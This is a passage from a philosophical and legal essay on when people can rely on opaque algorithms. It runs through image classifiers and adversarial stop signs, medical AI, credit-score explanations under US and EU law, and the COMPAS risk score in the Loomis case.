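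Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which often involve more steps than a person could check. If justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

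Goldman requires a process to be reliable but doesn't require people to show that it is, whereas Durán and Formanek ask researchers for reasons to trust it. A simulation of racial segregation, for instance, may begin by placing households at random. If its random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however carefully the programmers wrote the rest. Reasons for trust can come from testing the program against its equations and against measurements, from agreement between models with different structures, from the past success of similar methods, and from expert knowledge. Each of these reasons needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

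In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a record of success is only evidence of reliability. He also looks for evidence in how well an algorithm fits with scientific knowledge and how well its results hold up when the relevant experts debate and test them.

Durán's main illustration is a notorious 2016 experiment in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom courts had convicted or police were seeking. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original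 network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with the curve of a person's mouth.

This verdict is sensible but fits awkwardly with his definition. If a reliable algorithm is just one whose outputs are true most of the time, a classifier that kept performing this well on new faces would be reliable, with or without a theory. Durán's appeal to criminology makes more sense as a reason to doubt that the classifier would keep performing this well.

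In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical programs, arguing that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London also argues that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models endangers patients. He would restrict each program to the tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

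His argument concerns accuracy in use, which depends on doctors as well as programs, because even an accurate program doesn't save anyone if doctors ignore it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should account for this preference.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accordingly apply computational reliabilism to the person and the program together. Researchers speak of complementarity when the two make fewer or smaller errors together than either does alone:

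L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

Here L is the average penalty for errors on the same set of cases. Past complementarity is some evidence that a team is reliable, but two poor judges can satisfy the condition by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone. We can calculate L only after we know the right answers, so a doctor can't use the comparison to decide whom to believe about today's patient.

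### Property S

Cappelen and Dever object that nobody is yet entitled to call StopSignDetector a reliable detector of stop signs. Its developers had two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without, and they adjusted the network until the light blinked for nearly all of the first pile and almost none of the second. This shows that the network responds to *some* property, which Cappelen and Dever call S, that separates the piles. S is probably a very complicated relation among pixel values, which no one could grasp and perhaps no human language could express. Two networks trained on the same piles might even respond to different properties that coincide on every picture tested so far.

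The light is evidence of a stop sign on a new road only if S and stop signs still occur together there. Cappelen and Dever doubt that training gives anyone a reason to expect this. They argue that a correlation is dependable when a causal connection underlies it, and the causal connection we know about runs from S to the light. S may have matched the presence of stop signs in the two piles by coincidence.

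This overstates the problem. Stop signs do cause patterns in photographs of themselves, and training selected S because it was correlated with stop signs. Statistics also provides a reason to rely on the network that doesn't require any knowledge of S. Suppose the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 held-back pictures, chosen at random from the same source as the pictures it will meet in use. Its developers can then be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This assurance doesn't extend to pictures from a different source, or to pictures chosen to fool the network.

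In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered a real stop sign with marks that a passer-by might take for graffiti. An image classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in every photograph from their laboratory tests and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car, though a human driver would still have stopped. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

Cappelen and Dever point out that even calling this a misclassification assumes that the output is about stop signs. Someone who holds the evidence-only view can say only that the altered sign lacked S, or had too little of it, and that the classifier had been tracking S all along.

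The result from 2018 is a poor guide to what happens on roads now. Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that some published alterations worked every time against a particular function of a commercial sign-reading system, but that most did far worse across the systems they tested. This is likely in part because many such systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it for a few moments isn't enough. That design makes the car safer but doesn't bring S any closer to the property of being a stop sign. An accurate system also isn't automatically robust, and in 2026 Ferrario and colleagues still list robustness among the things that a comparison of error rates leaves out.

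### Patterns that people do not see

S may track real patterns that people don't notice, rather than being a defective version of what they recognise. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence for this possibility in 2019. They slightly changed pictures so that an existing network would classify, say, a dog as a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on pictures changed and labelled in this way. On ordinary pictures in ten categories, it was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The slight changes must have contained patterns that really are associated with cats, though people don't notice them.

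Such a pattern could be a useful property of the world that human vision misses, or a quirk of the data. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns may instead be artefacts of the way a network processes its input. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph. A viewer might mistake the flare for an object in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses produce it can use it to work out where the sun was. Whether a pattern misleads people therefore depends partly on what they know about its origin.

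In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) hesitates to credit networks with concepts, partly because of the kinds of mistakes they make. He takes concepts to be stable but revisable representations that a creature can recombine. For example, a dog plausibly has concepts of a threat and a hunting partner if it treats one dog sometimes as a threat and sometimes as a hunting partner, and another dog always as a threat. Boge instead credits networks with "functional concept proxies", internal structures that perform some of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that show how the two differ.

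A proxy can fail people in two opposite ways. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. A network may likewise learn a pattern that works only in its training and test data. Boge is more interested in a network that learns a pattern that holds generally but that no human has a concept for. People would be right to rely on it, but nobody would understand why it succeeded. Alfred's problem is that both networks can have the same excellent record until the misleading cue disappears.

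### Whether shared reference would help

Suppose that StopSignDetector and a driver do share the predicate "is a stop sign", in the sense that the blinking light and the driver's words refer to the same things. Whether this gives the driver a reason to rely on the light depends on what makes them refer to those things.

If the training label fixes what the light refers to, as in Cappelen and Dever's account of anchoring, the light refers to stop signs because people sorted the photographs by whether they showed one. It would still refer to stop signs if the developers had stopped training much too early and it missed every third sign. Because the light can share our reference and still be very unreliable, shared reference gives the driver hardly any reason to rely on it. Cappelen and Dever could invoke their knowledge principle and deny that a hopeless detector refers to stop signs, since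 nobody would learn about stop signs from it. But then reliability would help to determine what the light refers to, and the driver would have to know that the detector was reliable before knowing that the light refers to stop signs.

If the tracked property fixes the reference, the light refers to S and is almost never wrong about it. The driver and the detector then share a reference only if S is the property of being a stop sign, or at least is present exactly when a stop sign is. Shared reference would be an excellent reason to rely on the light. But to establish it, someone would have to show that S and stop signs occur together in snow, at dusk and under graffiti, and anyone who had shown that would already know that the detector was reliable.

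So reference and reliability can occur separately, and where they can't, reliability has to be established first. People might also share a word, verdicts or reasons with the detector, and none of these depends on a theory of reference. The word is optional, since the light can blink without a caption. The verdicts agree on ordinary photographs but disagreed on an altered sign in Eykholt's tests. The reasons differ, because a driver would mention the red octagon and the letters, while the network responds to S. The car's safety depends on agreement in verdicts. Shared reasons would matter mainly as a clue to whether that agreement will extend to signs that are new to both the driver and the network.

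A known reference does provide a standard for testing. A case that both Durán and London discuss shows why one is needed. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of dying. Hospitals treat these patients more aggressively than others, often in intensive care, so fewer of them die. Durán considers the system statistically accurate but thinks doctors can reasonably regard it as unreliable, because they expect a risk score to compare patients as if all received the same care. London says that the score is correct about the risk of death under standard practice, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care. They don't disagree about the figures, but nobody can say whether the tool is reliable until someone settles what the score is meant to measure.

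### Finding out whether S and stop signs stay together

Testing a detector where people intend to use it can reveal faults that the original test could not. Suppose that half the pictures in a test show stop signs, and that the light blinks for 99 per cent of these and for 1 per cent of the rest. In the test, 99 per cent of the blinks are right. On a road where only one picture in a hundred shows a stop sign, 10,000 pictures include 100 with a sign, and the light blinks for 99 of them. It also blinks for 99 of the other 9,900. Only half the blinks are now right, although neither the network nor the relation between S and stop signs has changed.

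Often the relation between the tracked property and the target changes too. Durán blames a similar change for the difficulties of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. He calls such programs locally reliable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) similarly treats a tool as reliable only under a specified range of conditions.

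People must also decide how finely to divide those conditions, a difficulty that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises against computational reliabilism. If a doctor and a program disagree and we want to believe the more reliable one, our choice may depend on the level at which we compare them. Suppose StopSignDetector correctly classifies 99 per cent of 900 pictures taken in clear weather and 50 per cent of 100 taken in snow, while a driver correctly classifies 93 per cent of each group. The detector is more reliable overall, by 94.1 per cent to 93, but the driver should ignore that comparison on a snowy morning. Finer divisions are more relevant to the case at hand but leave fewer past cases to judge by, and the definition of reliability does not specify how fine the divisions should be.

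Monitoring continues the test during daily use, which matters because conditions change after training and developers update their models, so last year's results may come from what is effectively a different detector. But monitoring detects errors only after they happen, and only if somebody records the right answers. Recording them is fairly easy for stop signs, since anyone can go and look.

Causal knowledge helps to decide which new cases resemble the old ones. Engineers who knew that S depended on the red octagon could predict that the light would still work with a different camera but might fail under heavy snow. If they found that S depended instead on the poles that hold up the signs in one city, they would know not to sell the detector in another. Cancer researchers have had to look for similar shortcuts in pictures of skin. Still, London's example of the mastectomies is a warning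 against trusting a causal story merely because it sounds right, and such a story is best used to suggest which tests to run.

### Whether the two approaches converge

Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a satisfactory theory of evidence and reliability, one that handled cases such as altered signs, would come very close to being a theory of content. If so, Alfred would still be doing philosophy of language in working out such a theory.

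This point has some merit, because a detector is always reliable about something, and the pneumonia score shows how much can depend on what that is. Durán makes a similar point in his own theory when he asks whether an algorithm implements the right concept. He notes that a program that defines health by normal biological measurements may work well for one community but misjudge people in another that regards anyone who has received a blood transfusion as unhealthy. Error rates alone wouldn't show which definition the program ought to use.

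But the content needed to judge reliability can come entirely from the people who do the testing. Foresters use the rings in a trunk as evidence of a tree's age, and they know when the method fails, for instance when drought leaves a ring missing. They need the concept of a year to do this, but nobody concludes that the tree refers to years or that a missing ring is a false statement about one. Similarly, engineers can state precisely how often and in what weather the red light coincides with stop signs without deciding whether the light means anything.

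The conjecture is most plausible if the tracked property fixes content, because a full account of what the light responds to would then also be an account of what it means. But Cappelen and Dever's own theory lets a badly trained detector refer to stop signs because of how people labelled its training photographs, and even a complete measurement of the detector's performance would not reveal that history. On their view, then, a theory of what the light means should remain distinct from a theory of its reliability, and a driver who wants to know whether to trust the light needs the theory of reliability.

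## Creditworthiness: credit scores and the reasons lenders must give

Lenders can check a credit score against what borrowers later did, but first they have to decide what counts as failing to repay. As a result, "high risk" has a much narrower meaning in a credit file than in conversation. In the United States and the European Union, the law entitles applicants to some explanation of why a lender refused them, but it doesn't clearly entitle them to know what the score was meant to predict.

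### What the score forecasts

Credit bureaus collect records of people's loans, bank accounts and contracts, and sell assessments of those people to banks, shops and phone companies. The best-known German bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes SCHUFA's score as a forecast of how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as others in the group did.

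A credit-scoring model needs training labels, so somebody has to choose which event to predict and over what period. FICO scores, which many American lenders use, forecast whether a borrower will fall at least ninety days behind on a debt within two years. European banking rules also treat a delay of ninety days as a main sign of default, but require banks to estimate the probability of default over one year. Under either definition, a borrower who pays every instalment sixty days late has not defaulted, and neither has one who pays on time for two years and then stops.

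These choices can change who counts as risky. Suppose Omar works at a seaside hotel, falls behind on his payments every winter and catches up every spring. Petra has a steady salary, but her mortgage payments may rise sharply in two years, when her fixed interest rate ends. The chances below are invented.

| Event and period | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days late within one year | 40% | 2% |
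| 90 days late within one year | 3% | 1% |
| 90 days late within four years | 6% | 9% |

Omar and Petra are the same in every row. A lender that refuses everyone whose risk is above 5 per cent would refuse only Omar under the first definition, neither of them under the second, and both under the third, where Petra is the worse risk.

The choice of population matters too, because lenders only learn whether people repay if somebody lends to them. Suppose 1,000 freelancers apply for loans, and loan officers read their bank statements and lend to the 200 with large savings. Four of the 200 default, or 2 per cent. If the lender had also accepted the other 800, 76 of them would have defaulted, and the default rate for all 1,000 would have been 8 per cent. A model trained on the lender's records, with occupation but not savings among its inputs, will put every freelancer's risk at about 2 per cent.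 Lenders do try to estimate how the people they rejected would have behaved, but they can't test the assumptions behind those estimates without lending to some of those people.

In ordinary speech, a creditworthy person is honest about money and can afford the debt. The German statute on scoring that the Court considered in *OQ* similarly mentions a person's "ability and willingness to pay". A record of defaults doesn't show whether someone was unable or unwilling to pay, which limits its construct validity as a measure of trustworthiness, however well it predicts a lender's losses. A widow who has never needed to borrow may also seem very creditworthy to her neighbours, but a credit bureau has hardly any records it can use to group her with similar people.

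### A scorecard with three inputs

Many lenders still use scorecards, which assign points to an applicant's characteristics and add them up. The scorecard below is invented. "Default" means falling ninety days behind within two years, and the lender requires 120 points. One applicant, Nadia, has 95, so the lender refuses her.

| Input | Points available | Nadia's record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
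| Time at current address | Under 2 years: 20; 2 to 5 years: 35; over 5 years: 50 | 1 year | 20 |
| Age of oldest credit account | Under 2 years: 15; 2 to 8 years: 35; over 8 years: 60 | 3 years | 35 |
| Share of card limit in use | Over 70%: 10; 30 to 70%: 40; under 30%: 60 | 50% | 40 |
| Total | | | 95 |

Developers usually scale the points so that a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that 20 points do so here, and that at 120 points fifteen borrowers repay for every one who defaults. For a total of S points,

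odds of repayment = 15 × 2^((S − 120)/20)

At the cut-off, the chance of default is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. Nadia's odds of repaying are about 6.3 to 1, so her chance of default is about 14 per cent.

The lender now has to tell Nadia why it refused her. It could rank the inputs by how many points she fell short of the maximum on each. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US federal regulator of consumer lending, describes two other comparisons in its official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender may compare an applicant's points on each input with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose those who just passed averaged 32, 40 and 50 points on the three inputs, and all applicants averaged 38, 55 and 51.

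| Input | Points below the maximum | Points below those who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of card limit in use | 20 | 10 | 11 |

If the lender gives two reasons, Nadia's letter will mention her address and her card under the second comparison, and her oldest account and her address under the third. The CFPB accepts both methods, and both letters would be accurate, but only the one that mentions her card would prompt her to pay down her card debt.

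She would not learn from either letter how to pass. She needs 25 more points. Using less than 30 per cent of her card limit would add 20, and staying at her address for another year would add 15, so she would have to do both. Her oldest account could also add the 25 points by itself, but only once it is more than eight years old.

### When the names are right and the reason is missing

On a scorecard, the points for card use are the same whatever the applicant's address, so a lender can state how many points Nadia lost on each input. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Lenders who use such models need an attribution method, which divides the model's output among its inputs.

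A common approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from a reference applicant and replaces that person's details with the actual applicant's, one at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages the changes that each detail brings. Suppose a model has learned that people who move house for a new job repay well, while people who move and keep the same job often don't, perhaps because many of them have just divorced or lost their home. It gives these chances of default:

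| | Same job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Same home | 5% | 9% |
| Recent move | 15% | 7% |

Tom has recently moved and has kept his job, so the model estimates his risk at 15 per cent. The reference applicant has not moved but has a new job, and the model estimates that risk at 9 per cent. We can get from the reference applicant to Tom by changing one feature at a time. If we change the home first, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, and changing the job then raises it by 8. If we change the job first, the risk falls by 4 points, and changing the home then raises it by 10. On average, the move contributes 4 points and the job 2, which add up to the 6-point difference between Tom and the reference applicant.

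A refusal letter might then list "length of residence" and "length of employment", both of which did affect the result. But Tom would naturally take the second to mean that he hasn't been in his job long enough, when the model actually counts his long employment against him. The CFPB does not require lenders to prevent this misunderstanding, because they "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, it says a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

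The choice of reference applicant also affects which reasons appear in the letter. Tom's risk is 10 percentage points higher than that of someone who has kept both home and job, and all of the difference comes from the move. With that comparison, his job would no longer appear in the letter, though the model and his details would be the same.

Even a letter that described the combination correctly might not help Tom. He would learn that people who move without changing jobs default more often, but not why, or whether the reason applies to him. If he left his job for a new one, his score would improve, but giving up a steady income would hardly make him a safer borrower. Advice on raising a score helps people become more creditworthy only if the model's inputs affect whether people repay, and a model can forecast well from inputs that don't.

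Software can't try every order of hundreds of inputs, so it has to estimate their contributions. The CFPB warned in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that such explanations only approximate a model. It said lenders must be able to check the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

### The American duty to give specific reasons

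The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under its implementing regulation (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

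According to the CFPB, Congress added this duty in 1976 to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes. A factor's name alone is useful mainly for correcting mistakes. Under the official commentary, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason for its decision, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. An applicant with a new car would know that the lender's record was wrong, but one with an old car would learn little more than that its age had counted.

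In its 2022 circular, the bureau said that the duty also applied to lenders whose models were so complex that they couldn't identify the reasons for a refusal. Lenders could not use such a model if it prevented them from giving accurate reasons. A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist, and the bureau told them not to tick the nearest item when the true reason was not listed. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of what it paid. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

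The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not dispute their contents and might reinstate some. The regulation and its commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. But lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's stated view on hard cases such as the profession.

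A more substantial change took effect on 21 July 2026, when a new rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but Cooley lists no change to refusal notices. An applicant can therefore still find out that a model counted length of residence, but can no longer rely on the regulation's effects test to challenge its use.

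Regulators still worry about such factors. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained a rent record, because a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose that they used information from outside the application and their own files.

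From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law. Banks there must tell customers when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them, show them all the data an AI system used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Seeing the data would help Nadia if her file had the wrong address, but if every entry was right, she would learn less from it than from her points.

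### The European right to an explanation

The EU's rules come from its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two disputes about credit scores have largely settled how these provisions apply to lending.

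In the earlier case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

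In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as a decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. The court in Wiesbaden had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally would not have the information to do so. Under the ruling, bureaus whose scores lenders rely on heavily may produce them only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

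The later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), concerned how much a bureau must explain. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

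An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the bureau should also give her a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check this information. CK could then have repeated the calculation, as Nadia could with her scorecard.

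The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the person concerned is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If there really were two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between them. If it invoked trade secrets, it had to submit the disputed material to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on each side.

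The judges reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Some language versions call for useful or relevant information and others for important information, while the English "meaningful" can imply that the information is both understandable and worth having. The judges decided that these senses are complementary. Requiring both is a better standard than requiring familiar terms alone, because it rules out clear statements that tell people nothing as well as accurate formulas that nobody can follow.

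However, an applicant who is told "With two more years at your address and a lower card balance, you would have passed" learns what verdict the model would give in another case, but not why the address matters or what passing signifies. The lender can usually choose among many such statements, and the applicant may be unable to act on the one it chooses. Still, Tom would have learned from such a statement that his steady job counted against him, which an American lender's letter need not disclose.

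Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Anyone whom such a decision significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, may ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can help applicants even where a loan officer made the final choice. But the organisation using the system must give the explanation, which brings back the Court's worry that a bank may not know how a credit bureau calculated a score. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's central rules on high-risk systems, and a delay to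 the rules that define those systems could also affect when applicants can use Article 86.

### A score that people can work out themselves

SCHUFA has since tried to meet the demand for transparency by changing its score. The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced the old consumer score with one that assigns points for each of twelve criteria. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that people can see the criteria and calculate their own results. SCHUFA calls the new score "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks".

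The reform also addresses a problem like CK's. According to BIIA, a trade association for information companies, SCHUFA used to show consumers a "basic score" that was not the one businesses received. Consumers and businesses are now supposed to see the same score, but many businesses have not yet switched to it. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA says that about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its older industry scores have switched, and it expects around half of all customers to have done so by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, some people will still calculate a score that the company refusing them did not see.

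The criteria include how long a person has held their oldest credit card and lived at their current address, and how many enquiries companies have recently made about them. SCHUFA now counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, according to PwC Legal, so people who compare several offers before choosing a credit card no longer lose points for each. SCHUFA says the score does not use age, sex, origin or name, according to Biallo, a German consumer finance site. But nobody aged 22 can have held a credit card for fifteen years, so the score can still vary with age through the length of people's records.

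Publishing the points has not ended the complaints. The vzbv analysed accounts from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" although their finances had not changed, and they got only general answers when they asked why. Others had lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one of them asked. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored 695 out of a possible 999. The advisers chose striking cases, so these accounts can't show how common such problems are.

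They also do not show that the score is inaccurate. The vzbv objects that several of the criteria do not appear to indicate a higher risk of default, but a criterion can be predictive without seeming so. The bank BBVA explains in *The new SCHUFA score* that the score estimates risk from past contract information and does not assess someone's finances. Suppose that 1,000 people have the same answers on all twelve criteria as the man with the savings, and that 30 of them will default. Suppose also that 50 of the thousand are as rich as he is, and that none of those 50 will default. A score that corresponds to a 3 per cent risk is then correct for the group, but a lender can learn very little about him from it. He is therefore wrong to conclude from his ability to pay his bills that SCHUFA has miscalculated.

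A table of points can help people find errors in their files, but it doesn't explain why moving house should count, because it doesn't include the default rates behind the criteria. People would need those rates, for example among those who moved last year and those who didn't, to judge whether each criterion deserves its points.

It is also doubtful how many people will try. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked. The article appeared the day after the launch, so the survey is weak evidence about the new version. Still, it suggests that publishing a method will not by itself make applicants understand it.

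Section 37a of the German Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, applies from November 2026 and sets requirements for transparency and for the data that bureaus may use. The vzbv still wants to know how the provision will protect people from criteria unrelated to payment, and how the validity of the data and models will be ensured.

### What lenders and applicants have to share

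None of these laws requires lenders and applicants to agree on the decision. Applicants may still believe they would have repaid, and the GDPR gives them a right to contest the decision for that reason. The laws also barely regulate what the decision is called, and an American lender may describe a refusal in any words that fit.

Much of the American law concerns what a lender's words refer to, but only its words for the inputs. A lender that considered only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would also cover other kinds. The 2023 circular applied the same principle to professions and shops. These rules ensure that the lender and the applicant understand a factor named in a letter to be the same thing. The European judgments go further towards shared reasons, since an explanation of the principles applied should tell people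 whether a factor counted for or against them.

Both systems are much less definite about what the score itself refers to. No American rule on refusal notices requires a lender to state which event the score predicts, over what period, or whose records the model was trained on. A European court could hold that these facts are among the "principles actually applied", but the Court of Justice has not said so in either judgment. CK's case is a reason to include them. Dun & Bradstreet apparently had two results for her, both labelled creditworthiness, and nobody could tell whether they conflicted or measured different things.

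European law requires some assurance that scores are reliable. In *OQ*, the Court of Justice noted that a national law permitting automated scoring must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. Regulators and courts can check whether a bureau complies, but applicants normally can't, and seeing the points on a scorecard doesn't help them check. Nadia would lose the same 25 points for her oldest account whether or not the lender had ever tested its scorecard on people who had recently begun to borrow.

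The missing information can be short and non-technical. SmartCredit's imaginary developers might struggle to explain why its network gave Lucie 550, but a lender with a scorecard could write to Nadia: "Of the people we lent to whose scores were like yours, about 14 in 100 fell ninety days behind within two years." She could then see that the claim was about a group. Since the lender's cut-off is 120, she could also ask how many people with 95 points it had ever accepted.

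## Recidivism risk: what a court learns from "high risk"

American courts use risk scores when they decide whether to release people before trial, how to sentence them and when to grant parole. On COMPAS, the best-known of these tools, "high risk" means that the defendant ranks high in a comparison group, though to a judge it sounds like a statement about what that defendant will probably do. COMPAS's developers had to judge its success by arrests and convictions, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a dispute about what a judge can learn from such a score.

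### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The facts come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including reckless endangerment and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them in sentencing.

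The judge ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. A bar chart showed Loomis's risk, from 1 to 10, of misconduct before trial, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. All three scores were in the high range. The report included a warning that nobody should use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". In ruling out probation, the judge said that Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend", although COMPAS has no category above "high".

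Loomis received two years in prison for fleeing and four for taking the car, followed by five years of supervision. Cane's *State v. Loomis*, a summary for law students, wrongly says he received the maximum sentence. He faced seventeen and a half years, well above the eleven he received, including supervision. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016) gives him six years for fleeing the police, but that was the prison time for both offences together. COMPAS is not a neural network, though it often features in discussions of AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that attempts to reconstruct it point to a simple weighted sum.

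Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its weights secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It noted that the score was partly based on 21 answers about his record, such as his twelve previous arrests, and that Loomis could check these. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

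The Court nevertheless required future reports to warn judges that:

- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

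Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack added that they may "consider" a COMPAS score but not "rely" on it. The distinction is hard to apply, because a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and a judge whose decision it changes has relied on it to that extent.

These warnings are sensible, but a judge who read them all would still not know how likely a person rated "high risk" is to reoffend.

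### A rank that looks like a probability

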